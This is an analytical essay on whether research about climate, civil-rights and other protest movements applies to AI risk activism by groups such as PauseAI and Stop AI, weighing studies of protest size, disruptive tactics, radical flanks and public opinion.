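# Does evidence from climate and civil-rights protest apply to activism on AI risk?

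## How AI protest groups and their critics use research on earlier movements

AI risk activism is public campaigning, including street protest, to slow, pause or ban the development of advanced AI. Campaigners mainly fear that companies will build systems more capable than any human, lose control of them and cause human extinction. Many also worry about mass unemployment, autonomous weapons and the loss of democratic control. For years, people with these fears worked mostly out of public view, in safety jobs at AI companies, in think tanks and in government. The main protest groups were founded only in 2023 and 2024, so they have almost no record of their own to learn from. They look to older movements, especially climate protest, and to the social scientists who study those movements. People who expect protest to harm the cause use the same history to argue against it.

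### The groups and their demands

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023, according to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (2025), from the AI newsletter Transformer. PauseAI is a network of local groups that asks for a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems, an idea that came from an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), the British chapter's lead organiser describes the final goal as a worldwide agreement under which an international agency decides when anyone may safely build more powerful systems. For now, the chapter campaigns for smaller measures, such as a law that would make AI developers liable for harm. PauseAI does not let its members break the law.

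That rule led to a split. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who met through PauseAI, wanted to use civil disobedience. PauseAI's leaders refused, and the two founded Stop AI in 2024. The new group wants a permanent ban. In its written proposal, it calls on governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI and destroy every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That threshold now covers practically every chatbot in wide use. The group would also outlaw AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

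Stop AI is best known for blocking doors. In February 2025 police arrested three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, at OpenAI's offices. Morgan (2026) reports in the magazine UnHerd that Reichstadter left the group that August after internal disputes, and on 1 September began a 30-day hunger strike outside the headquarters of Anthropic, another leading AI company. In November Stop AI expelled Kirchner after he struck the group's new leader, who said that Kirchner also told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI alerted the police, publicly restated its commitment to non-violence, and has since talked less about extinction and more about surveillance, weapons and jobs.

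### How large the protests have been

Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, its director Joseph Miller says in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Protests for a pause soon spread, and *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) counted 13 countries by May 2024. But they stayed small. As of about a year before its 2026 review, PauseAI UK's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, explains the low turnout by saying that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

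On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Some marchers wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they support a pause. Others had come for different reasons, and about half belonged to Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harm that existing AI products do. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI's international organisation, told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything," according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* (2026).

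Estimates of growth depend on who in the mixed crowd is counted. PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled "(very) roughly" every seven months. A reader who commented on *One year of PauseAI UK* recalculated attendance without the Pull the Plug half and got about 20, 20, 40 and 150 people at four protests over two and a half years. Those figures show growth, but it is hard to see a steady doubling in only four numbers, the first two of which are the same.

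The largest protest to date came on 21 November 2026, when about 1,000 people, most of them young, walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. PauseAI UK organised the march to demand an international treaty temporarily halting the training of the most advanced models, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* (2026), a report in the Caracas newspaper Ciudad CCS. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives the same turnout and adds that PauseAI described the rally as its largest. Turnout was higher than the organisers' own growth rate implied, since doubling every seven months from February's 300 would have produced about 730 people by then. In September, after news of AI agents hacking companies, tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days.

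Two weeks later, on 5 December, several hundred people joined a London march that Pull the Plug organised with Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group known for blocking roads and bridges. Some placards would have suited a PauseAI rally, but in its invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* (2026), Pull the Plug writes about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres, and asks for regulation and democratic oversight. That puts the march at the edge of AI risk activism as defined here.

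### What the campaigners borrow

Stop AI explicitly bases its plan on protest research. Its proposal cites political scientist Erica Chenoweth's 3.5% rule, the observation that almost no government withstood a campaign in which 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Stop AI describes the research as being about overthrowing tyrannical governments. It applies the research to its own case by declaring the US government tyrannical because, it says, the government refuses to protect people from AI. Later in the proposal, the group makes the broader claim that non-violence is twice as effective as violence at winning "high level political demands" in general.

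It is also not quite clear how literally Stop AI takes the 3.5% figure. The proposal describes it as "only meant to show the power of peaceful protest", but the next paragraph uses it as a target. The group says it will bring 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, first in the United States, and then "we can stop AI development". With a US population of about 340 million, that means roughly 12 million protesters.

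The proposal also cites Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that used roadblocks and barricades to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. Stop AI credits the group with winning that demand with far less than 1% of the population, and concludes that blocking company entrances, which Stop AI also does, works. It adds that a small group that kept barricading AI offices and data centres could "very easily" stop the technology. The proposal therefore relies on two theories of success, that a movement needs enormous numbers and that a few determined people blocking entrances are enough, and evidence for one would not be evidence for the other.

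PauseAI uses research more modestly in its guide to organising a protest. The guide encourages people to go ahead even alone, since a protest with one participant can have a big impact if the media notice. It says protests "can and often will" move public opinion, voting, companies and policy. It also says there is "no evidence" that a protest lowers support for its own cause unless it is violent. Taken literally, that claim applies to Stop AI's peaceful blockades as well as PauseAI's lawful marches. PauseAI must therefore either have other reasons for its ban on lawbreaking or trust the claim less than the wording suggests. The guide does warn organisers that some people "already think we're crazy" and that they should take care not to confirm it.

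The advice to copy climate activists is about as old as the AI protests themselves. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, argued in 2023 that activism would have been the right response to climate change in 1970, even without a finished plan for solving the problem. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he concluded that people worried about AI should see what works for climate activists, which he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, which he published in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective that February, gave a reason to expect AI to be the easier target. Only a handful of large companies could build the most advanced systems, he wrote, and companies, unlike the states that hold nuclear weapons, have no armies and hate public blame. He also rejected violence.

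AI protest groups also learn from people who worked in earlier movements. Reichstadter went on hunger strike over climate change in Miami in 2022, three years before he did so over AI. Members of Extinction Rebellion now mentor Stop AI, one of its organisers told Morgan. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who began his career in environmental policy, learned from climate campaigning not to let industry set the narrative and not to let the issue become partisan, as climate did in the United States. Miller prefers the British campaign against slavery as a model because it changed public opinion quickly. But two decades passed, as Transformer points out, between the founding of the campaign's main committee in 1787 and the act that banned the slave trade, and many AI campaigners think they have only a few years.

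Researchers have found that actions which win attention and apply pressure also tend to lower public support for the movement, a problem they call the activist's dilemma. Critics of AI protest have a similar worry. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, fears that a strategy of seeking popular support will link reasonable safety organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Critics also doubt that AI resembles the older causes, and Leicht thinks it is poorly suited to a broad coalition.

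### When a finding carries over

*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* (2023), a forum post by someone from the climate movement, was one of the early calls for climate-style disobedience over AI. The writer credits groups such as Extinction Rebellion with much of what governments have recently done about climate, but warns that copying a method from one movement to another "just doesn't work", because culture, organisation and history differ.

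The general problem is whether a result found for one movement, place and time holds for another. This is known as transfer, or among researchers as external validity. A study can be right about its own cases and still mislead anyone who applies it elsewhere. Suppose researchers study bus boycotts in ten towns where the boycotters buy most of the tickets, and find that the bus companies soon give in. Campaigners in a big city read the study and call their own boycott, but the company hardly notices because they and their supporters buy only one ticket in fifty. The boycotts in the study worked by cutting the companies' income, and the city campaigners buy too few tickets to cut it by much.

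So it helps to ask what made the original result happen, and whether AI protest has it too. Five conditions seem worth checking.

An earlier movement used as evidence should have had the same kind of goal. Some movements try to bring down a ruler and others try to change a policy, and a government may resist one far harder than the other. PauseAI and Stop AI both want a policy change, though a very large one, from several governments. Stop AI plans to win in the United States and then help people in China and Russia resist their governments.

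The tactics in a study should also match those of the group citing it. A march with a police escort, a blocked entrance and a hunger strike may have quite different effects on people who see or hear of them, so PauseAI and Stop AI cannot always rely on the same study.

Size is the easiest condition to check. The thousand people who marched in London in November were about 0.0015% of the British population. An effect found in protests by millions of people may be proportionally smaller in a march of this size, or absent.

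Protests also differ in what the public knew and thought beforehand. When an issue is familiar, people have already taken sides, but a protest about a new issue may be the first they hear of it. Stop AI is encouraged by 2023 polls in which 72% of Americans wanted AI development to slow down and 63% wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. These polls measure whether people agree when asked, but not salience, which is how much an issue is on people's minds without prompting. PauseAI UK expects the progress of AI itself to alarm people and wants to be ready to organise them when it does, so it does not see persuading the public as its main job.

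The last condition is the route by which protest gets results. Omar Wasow's research on the American civil-rights protests of the 1960s, for instance, traces their influence through news coverage to votes. Protest can also put pressure directly on a government or a company, and a finding about one route is weak evidence about the others. AI campaigners use several routes at once. The February march addressed company chiefs, the November march addressed the prime minister, and the hunger strikers sat outside the laboratories.

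*One year of PauseAI UK* describes two routes to influence. In the first, modelled on the American sugar industry, 10,000 dedicated volunteers become a lobby that no British politician can ignore, with 20 of them in every constituency writing to their member of parliament and asking for meetings. In the second, the protests keep doubling until an AI disaster short of extinction frightens the country, a million people march in Westminster, and the prime minister has to open talks on a global pause. The commenter who had counted the protesters again gave rough odds for the second route: one in two that the doubling continues, one in ten that a disaster of the right size occurs, and one in ten that the government then acts because of the march. Together these give a probability of half a percent. The commenter said the odds were guesses, but research on earlier movements can at least inform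 the last one, since governments have faced very large crowds before.

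## What records of past campaigns and elections show

### Where the 3.5% rule came from

In the 2000s Chenoweth and another political scientist, Maria Stephan, compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, recording whether each was mainly violent and whether it reached its goal. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53% of the time and violent ones about 26%. All 323 were maximalist campaigns, which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. As an article for PBS (2023) points out, the researchers left out campaigns for civil rights, women's suffrage and animals, where success is harder to judge than in a campaign to overthrow a dictator.

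Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference largely to participation. Many kinds of people can join a peaceful campaign, and when enough of them do, some of the soldiers and officials who keep a ruler in power change sides.

The numbers depend on how accurate the historical record is. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) notes that the two researchers had to rely on accounts of very different movements, in different languages and kinds of media. Alexei Anisin, another critic, argues that the list omits failed nonviolent uprisings, which would make peaceful protest look more successful than it was. He adds that protesters threw stones and burned cars in some of the successful campaigns classed as nonviolent. Chenoweth and a colleague have since expanded the dataset and corrected errors in it.

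The 3.5% rule comes from the same records. Every listed campaign that brought more than 3.5% of the population into sustained nonviolent action had won, and Chenoweth publicised the pattern in a TED talk. By the time Robson (2019) described it for BBC readers in *The '3.5% rule'*, the popular version was that such campaigns had "never failed to bring about change".

Chenoweth is more careful about the rule in the 2020 paper *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calling it "a tendency, rather than a law" and reporting that an uprising in Bahrain failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. The New European's *The 3.5% rule needs protesting* gives Hong Kong as another example, where some two million of seven million people joined the pro-democracy protests. Chenoweth also notes that most successful nonviolent movements never reached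 3.5%. An explainer from the Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth teaches, wrongly describes the rule as the observation that most successful movements did reach it.

The Commons Library, an online collection for activists, also quotes Chenoweth as saying that mass participation is usually "the tip of the iceberg", because many more people support the movement than ever join a protest. This remark matters more than the previous one for anyone who wants to use 3.5% as a target, because it means the crowd is partly a sign of support that the movement has already won. Organisers who got 3.5% of a country onto the streets without that wider support would not be repeating what the earlier movements did.

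Large crowds also seem to achieve less than they used to. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) cites Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns have reached their lowest success rate in more than a century, even though they are larger and more frequent than ever. Many recent movements formed quickly on social media and have no stable leaders, which makes it harder to agree on demands and keep going. If phones make it easier to gather a crowd, a crowd of a given size may also be weaker evidence of commitment than in 1960.

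### From toppling rulers to changing policy

Before Stop AI cited the rule, Extinction Rebellion had applied it to climate policy, arguing that success was guaranteed once 3.5% of a population joined a sustained protest. Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, objected that the data come from campaigns against autocrats and occupying armies, while Extinction Rebellion works in liberal democracies. Matthews was a member of the group and wanted to improve its strategy. He worried that misreading a study could lead a movement to misdirect its effort.

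His objection applies somewhat more strongly to AI. The mismatch between dictatorships and democracies is the same, but there are two further problems. First, a ruler needs the population's cooperation, and a country can become ungovernable when millions of people withdraw it. An AI company depends instead on engineers, chips, electricity and investors, so it can keep training models while millions protest. Second, partial victories achieve less. A climate campaign that wins in one country has cut some emissions, but a pause in one country may hand the lead to companies in another, which is why PauseAI asks for a treaty. In the campaigners' favour, if they could persuade a government to want a pause, it would have few companies to police.

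AI protests are also far smaller than 3.5% of the population. In Britain, which has about 69 million people, 3.5% is 2.4 million. The largest AI march drew about 1,000, so turnout would have to grow 2,400-fold. Even if it doubled every seven months, as PauseAI UK says it roughly has, reaching 2.4 million would take about six and a half years. Stop AI's target for the United States is five times the British figure.

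Records of campaigns with smaller goals than bringing down a government may suit AI campaigners better. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) summarises research by Temper and colleagues on several hundred campaigns against fossil-fuel projects around the world. Campaigners got 28% of the coal projects cancelled or delayed and 26% of the fracking projects cancelled. Of the pipelines they opposed, 39% were stopped or suspended or lost key investors. Opponents of oil and gas extraction had their demands met in 18% of cases.

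The fund pays for climate protest, so it has an interest in such numbers. The numbers also lack a comparison with unopposed projects, some of which fail too, and protesters may pick projects that are already in trouble. For AI, the closest equivalent is a campaign against a single data centre. Local opponents might well win such a campaign, but the company can often build elsewhere.

### Civil-rights protest and the vote

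Extinction Rebellion's strategists also pointed to the American civil-rights movement when they explained their plan for mass arrests, according to an article on the website Resilience. The most detailed test of how protest affected that movement's cause is Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), which covers Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Agenda seeding is Wasow's term for how a group with little power uses protest to get its issue into the news and onto politicians' agendas.

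He compared counties near nonviolent protests with counties farther away, tracking each county from one presidential election to the next. This removes the effect of permanent differences between counties, such as one having always been more liberal. He also matched counties that were similar in the ways he could measure. Counties close to nonviolent protests gave the Democrats, by then the party of civil rights, 1.6–2.5% more of the vote. But neither method rules out that people protested more where opinion was already changing.

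Wasow had better evidence on violent protest, from a natural experiment. After the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, violence broke out in many American cities. Rain tends to keep people indoors, so Wasow used that month's rainfall as a stand-in for random assignment and looked at how people voted in November. To focus on white voters, he limited some analyses to counties that were at least 90% white. He estimates that the violence moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency.

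In Wasow's study, only the result on violence rests on a natural experiment. A peaceful AI group that cites the study in support of marching is therefore relying on the study's weaker evidence.

Even the stronger half has problems. Rain falls on whole regions at once, so neighbouring counties are not separate tests, and any other difference between wet and dry regions that year could distort the result. The estimate is also imprecise, with the top of the range five times the bottom. Other research on violent protest has mixed findings. Wasow cites a study by Ryan Enos and colleagues, which found that rioting in Los Angeles moved voters in a liberal direction on some education measures. Enos praised Wasow's attempt to isolate cause and effect, but told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that lessons from the 1960s need caution because racial tension was near its peak and the destruction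 was far greater.

Wasow argues that protests changed votes through news coverage. He collected about 275,000 front-page headlines and found that nonviolent protests predicted headlines about civil rights, while violent ones predicted headlines about riots. Public concern could rise quickly. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem went from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by the middle of 1963. However, Wasow had no county-level data on news coverage, so he could not directly test whether protests affected votes through it.

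Peaceful protesters got that coverage in large part because they met with repression. Movement leaders chose Birmingham and Selma in Alabama partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers in front of cameras. Where the police held back, the press often lost interest. One reporter called an unprecedented picket line in Mississippi "a dull story", explaining that in such situations "blood and guts are news". Wasow therefore expects a peaceful protest that meets no violence to have a smaller effect, although the coverage it does get should still be about the protesters' demands.

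AI marches in London are peaceful, and police walk alongside them. Campaigners can still make news through hunger strikes, blockades or large crowds, and the peaceful March on Washington got its coverage in 1963 because of its size. But a photograph of a policeman beating a marcher in Selma showed readers the injustice that the marchers were protesting against, whereas a photograph of police carrying someone away from OpenAI's door shows readers a trespass and gives them no evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

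The nearest substitute is probably an AI accident or a hacking incident, which does show the danger. News of that kind brought PauseAI UK its surge of sign-ups in September. Protesters cannot stage such an event, but they can prepare for one. Wasow's theory is about a stigmatised minority facing a hostile majority, whereas most Americans already tell pollsters they want AI to slow down. So the part of his theory about getting an issue into the news seems more useful to AI campaigners than the part about overcoming hostility.

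### What a rainy day can reveal

The Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending, drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people to rallies in more than 500 places on 15 April 2009. Rallies tend to be biggest where people already agree with them, so simply comparing large and small rallies is a poor way to measure their influence. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) therefore compared counties where it rained that day with counties that had been about equally likely to get rain but stayed dry.

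Rain cut turnout at the rallies roughly in half. In dry counties, rally turnout was higher by 0.082 percentage points of the population, and the share of the whole population that voted Republican in the 2010 House elections was higher by 1.04 percentage points. If rain affected votes only by keeping people away from the rallies, dividing the second difference by the first gives the effect of one protester, which is 12.59 extra Republican votes.

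The researchers checked that the rain did not also "predict" the 2008 results, which it could not have caused. They then repeated the analysis with rainfall from 627 other April days in earlier years. On 9.1% of those days, the apparent effect on Republican votes was larger, in either direction, than on the day of the rallies, so the voting result is suggestive but not conclusive. The study's many outcomes are more convincing together, since only 2.9% of the other days produced a larger average effect across all the outcomes.

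AI campaigners may learn more from how the rallies worked than from how many votes they won. Counties with dry weather for the first rallies later had about 13% more local organisers than rainy ones, and roughly twice the turnout at the next year's rallies. Madestam and colleagues think that people met at the first rally, formed local groups and then persuaded their neighbours. This explanation fits PauseAI UK's plan for volunteers in every constituency better than its hope for one enormous march after a disaster.

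There are several reasons to doubt that the figure of 12.59 votes per protester applies to AI protests. If it did, the 300 people who marched in London in February 2026 would be worth about 3,800 votes, or six in each British constituency.

A voter whom the Tea Party won over could vote Republican, but it is unclear which party someone persuaded by a march about AI risk would choose, especially if campaigners keep the issue nonpartisan.

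The setting was also different. The average Tea Party rally, counted by county, drew 815 people, not far from the size of the largest AI march. But hundreds of rallies took place on the same day, and the movement soon had its own candidates and donors. The study estimates how much one more person added to that larger movement, not what 300 people achieve by themselves. Those extra people were the ones whom rain would have kept at home, and they may have been more moderate than the regulars and better placed to persuade their friends. At the London march, half the crowd had come with a different group and different demands.

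Finally, the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 21 votes per protester, so the 3,800 votes could be anywhere from 1,300 to 6,300. Madestam and colleagues put the national effect at 3.2–5.8 million votes, which works out at only about seven per protester. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in The American Prospect, gave seven to fourteen.

Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) later used the weather to study the effects of the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. Where it rained that day, people were less supportive of environmental spending in surveys taken between 1977 and 1993, and babies born in the 1980s had more birth defects, which pollution can cause. Rain on the surrounding days had no such effect. The change in attitudes was concentrated among people who were of school age in 1970. These findings are encouraging for a movement that can wait years for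 results, but many AI campaigners think theirs cannot.

Larreboure and González (2021) used unusual weather to study the 2017 Women's March and found that it increased the vote for women candidates. An average of the Tea Party and Women's March results, with more weight on the more precise one, links a one-percentage-point rise in the share of people protesting to a gain of about 12 points in the favoured candidates' vote share. But this average rests on only two studies. If two equally precise studies had found no effect and gone unpublished, the true average would be about half as large.

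Using rain to estimate a protest's effect can also give misleading results. In a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, rain about a month before the protests began appeared to affect the election almost as much as rain during them. All these protests were also large, nationwide and American, with aims within the normal range of politics. AI protests are much smaller, and a worldwide halt to a major technology is a more unusual demand.

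### Fourteen waves of protest

Researchers who study a single movement tend to choose a famous one, often famous because it seems to have mattered. Gethin and Pons avoided this by starting from a record of nearly every protest in the United States from 2017 to 2022, about 110,000 events. They picked out 14 sudden waves of protest, on subjects including guns, immigration, climate and women's rights. For each wave, they checked whether national opinion changed after it began, and whether opinion changed more in counties that had protests. One of the surveys they used covered nearly 500,000 people.

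Tweets and Google searches about the issue jumped when a wave of protests began but returned to normal within about two weeks. More people also named the issue as one of the country's most important problems, but this effect faded after three or four months and mostly disappeared when the analysis excluded waves set off by a news event. People's views on policy hardly changed.

The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the killing of George Floyd in 2020. Gethin and Pons conclude in the revised version of their paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, that these protests increased support for the Democrats and led to more legislative activity on racial issues. Size does not explain the difference, since the first Women's March brought out more than four million people and had no lasting effect on opinion. Gethin and Pons suggest that protests that break the rules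 may achieve more than orderly ones. The video of Floyd's death may have mattered as much, because it showed the public the injustice itself, as the pictures from Selma had.

These results suggest that marches do not routinely change minds, but they do not quite contradict the Tea Party study. The Tea Party's influence seems to have come from local groups that kept working for a year and a half, and most of the 14 waves had no such organisation. Comparing counties also misses any effect that national news spreads evenly across the country. Even so, a study that covers every large wave is a better guide to the next protest than a study of one well-known success. The best initial guess for an AI march is a short burst of attention and little or no change in opinion. The smallest of the 14 waves, with somewhat under 30,000 people, was many times larger than any AI march so far.

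AI might be an exception because it is a newer issue. Most Americans had taken sides on guns and immigration long before 2017, and a protest may do more when people have not yet made up their minds. Gethin and Pons have some evidence on this, since they also measured the share of people who had any opinion. Three weeks into a wave of protests, that share had risen by about one percentage point, and by less when they counted only protests planned in advance.

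Gethin and Pons also found that protests generally caused no political backlash unless they turned violent. This supports the similar claim in PauseAI's guide for organisers, at least for marches and rallies. The evidence is weaker for protests that block doors, because the study did not test blockades separately.

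## What experiments and polls show about disruptive tactics

Psychologists have run experiments on blockades and other disruptive tactics. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, studied extreme protest action, which they define as protest that onlookers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. They ran six experiments with 3,399 people in total, according to Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*. The participants were Americans who did online tasks for small payments through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

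### Why disruption costs activists support

In one experiment, one group of participants watched news coverage of a protest against Donald Trump. Protesters stood in a busy street and stopped carloads of his supporters from reaching a campaign event, and the reporter said the protesters were forcing motorists into oncoming traffic. A second group saw a moderate protest and a third saw none. The researchers measured support for Trump before and after. As in the other experiments, they asked whether participants supported the movement and would join it at a future event.

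Support for Trump rose among people who saw the blockade and did not detectably change in the other two groups. An early draft, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The Activist’s Dilemma*, gives a p-value of 0.018, meaning chance alone would produce a change this large about 2% of the time. The test involved only about 110 people, and the shift, judging from the draft's figures, was small to moderate. Even liberals thought less of the protesters.

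Other experiments had similar results. Animal-rights activists who broke into a laboratory and freed the animals won less support than activists who marched outside. Conservatives thought less of anti-abortion campaigners who blocked the entrance to a clinic. Extreme action lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its central cause in five. Participants tended to judge the actions immoral, feel less emotional connection with the activists and identify with them less.

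A later experiment gives a better estimate of how much support a group can lose. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, described an animal-rights group to 1,116 Americans. Average support for the group was 3.94 on a seven-point scale when it marched and held teach-ins, and 2.99 when it used radical tactics. In the radical version, activists poured blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and some advocated violence against farmers. A sit-in at OpenAI's door is milder and would probably lose a group less support.

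Activists do not seem to expect disruptive tactics to reduce public support. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a pilot survey of 121 activists by Feinberg and colleagues. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and the activists generally believed it would increase public support. Such confidence is common among activists, so Stop AI's confidence in blockades is weak evidence that they work.

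### Whether publicity makes up for the loss

Everyone in these experiments saw the protest they were asked about, but in real life most people never hear of a quiet rally. James Özden of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, raised this objection after Just Stop Oil activists threw soup at a Van Gogh painting in October 2022. In *Why I could be wrong about SoupGate*, he argues that a protest's effect on opinion is its effect on each person who sees it multiplied by the number of people who do. If a march raises support by two points among 10,000 people and a blockade raises it by one point among a million, the blockade's total effect is fifty times as large.

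Disruption attracts attention. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion, which had moved away from disruption, held a march in London at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) counted newspaper articles and found that Just Stop Oil still got more coverage that month than Extinction Rebellion.

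But publicity helps only if seeing the protest increases support. If the blockade in the example lowers support by a point, reaching a million people makes the loss much larger. The relevant comparison is therefore between a disruptive protest and no protest, and five of the six experiments didn't make it. Özden cites another experiment, by Bugden, in which civil disobedience raised support less than a peaceful protest did but more than no protest did. The anti-Trump experiment included a no-protest group, and the blockade reduced support relative to that group. Özden replies that endangering motorists comes close to violence.

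Newer experiments on climate protest disagree about whether disruptive tactics reduce support only for the activists or also for their cause. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that disruptive actions, such as blocking public transport, reduced support for both the group and climate policies such as a carbon tax, compared with a control condition. More extreme actions caused larger losses. In experiments with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, Nylund and colleagues found that blockades and spray paint hurt the activists' standing, but they found no evidence of harm to the wider movement or its cause, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). In an American experiment, *Out of the labs and into the streets* (2025), activists also received less support for civil disobedience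 than for a legal march, but support for their demand to stop new oil and gas drilling stayed the same.

All these experiments suggest that a blockade makes people like the blockaders less. Its effect on the cause is less certain, and could be larger for an issue as new as AI risk than for climate.

In the press release *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements*, Feinberg and colleagues suggest that a little-known movement might consider more extreme action at first and become more moderate later. Stop AI fits that description. The experiments did not test this advice, since participants saw a protest once and gave their reactions. The researchers also warn that activists who seem to violate other people's rights may permanently alienate the public, in which case becoming moderate later would not help much.

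### Concern about climate after the protests

Polls can capture the effects of publicity, which experiments leave out. In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion occupied prominent places in central London for about two weeks. The share of British people who named the environment as one of the country's top three issues rose from 17% before the protests to 29% just after, according to figures in the Climate Emergency Fund's review. YouGov, which ran the poll, said that publicity from Extinction Rebellion had "undoubtedly" contributed to the rise, according to an article republished by Informed Comment (2022).

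That is a large jump in salience, but a before-and-after poll cannot separate the effect of the occupation from that of other news, including the school strikes that were also drawing attention to climate that year. Kenward and Brick surveyed British opinion before, during and after the protests, and also found that concern had increased, as had the belief that direct action was necessary. In an experiment, they showed people real news articles about the protests and found that the effect depended on the outlet that published the article.

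Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, studied many protests and found that Germans were 1.2% more likely to say they were concerned about climate change in the two weeks after one. The effect was small, though larger than that of a heat wave or dry spell. They found no significant backfire from any of the tactics they examined. Protests raised concern most before the public was widely aware of the consequences of climate change, which is encouraging for AI campaigners, whose issue is newer.

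The Climate Emergency Fund prefers polls to experiments, which it says produce most findings of backfire. It is right that the experiments are artificial, but its review is much less critical of polls that favour the kind of protest it funds. The two kinds of evidence may also conflict less than they seem to, because one person could easily have both of the reactions they measure. Experimenters have mostly found that people dislike the activists, while pollsters have mostly found that people worry more about the climate.

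### When radicals help moderates

A group that the public dislikes may still help its milder allies. A group that lobbies politicians may look reasonable next to people who throw stones, or the public may decide that the two are the same. Researchers call either influence a radical flank effect.

Simpson and colleagues tested this with 2,772 Americans in two experiments, one of them the animal-rights experiment described above. In the other, 1,656 people first read about a fictional group called Climate Action Today, which either held peaceful marches or damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Separately, the researchers varied the group's demand, either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, Global Warming Warning, which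 lobbied, petitioned and demonstrated peacefully.

Average support for the second group was 69.3 out of 100 when the first group was peaceful and 73.2 when it was destructive. Willingness to sign the second group's petitions or attend its events rose from 48.9 to 53.1. What the first group demanded made no difference. In the animal-rights experiment, support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on the seven-point scale. Neither experiment showed a change in support for the wider cause. Simpson and colleagues point out that reading about two groups in quick succession makes the contrast between them sharper than it might be in real life.

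From 7 to 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and commissioned YouGov to survey people just before the campaign and again afterwards. Among the 1,415 people who answered both times, the share who supported the goals of Friends of the Earth, a large and moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%.

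The rise alone is weak evidence, because there was no control group and the United Nations climate summit COP27 took place during the same fortnight. So the researchers also checked whether people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil had warmed more to Friends of the Earth, and found that they had, slightly. Support for climate policies rose too, but its link with increased awareness of Just Stop Oil was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Social Change Lab attributes the rise in policy support to the summit. It argues that if general climate news explained the Friends of the Earth result, awareness of Just Stop Oil would have been linked to policy support as well.

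That argument is reasonable but does not rule out other explanations. Someone who followed the news closely during those two weeks might have learned about Just Stop Oil and come to like Friends of the Earth for unrelated reasons. The survey also asked about both groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast. The study is not an independent check on the experiments either, since Simpson and Özden both co-wrote the version that Ostarek and colleagues published in 2024. The Climate Emergency Fund cites the three-point rise without mentioning the summit or the lack of effect on policy support.

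Other tests have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues used fake newspaper articles about a British campus campaign and an American anti-fracking movement. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one it only lowered support for the radicals. The preprint on extreme climate tactics found no benefit to moderates. Radical flanks probably do help moderates in some settings, but the effect is small, and it increases support for organisations rather than policies.

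### Did Just Stop Oil win its demand?

Just Stop Oil, which is Stop AI's best example of blockades working, announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests because it had won a ban on new oil and gas licences. The policy did change, and as of February 2026 Berglund and colleagues describe a ban on new North Sea licences as Labour government policy.

The protesters' contribution to the ban is harder to establish. Labour had promised it in opposition, while the Conservative government defended new licences, and the policy changed after Labour won the 2024 election. Just Stop Oil may have helped make licences an election issue. British newspapers ran 106 articles mentioning licences in March 2023 and 1,304 in August, and the increase followed a surge in coverage of the group. But the two parties were arguing about licences in the same months, which would have produced articles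 anyway. Berglund and colleagues conclude that nobody can know whether the parties would have taken different positions without the protests.

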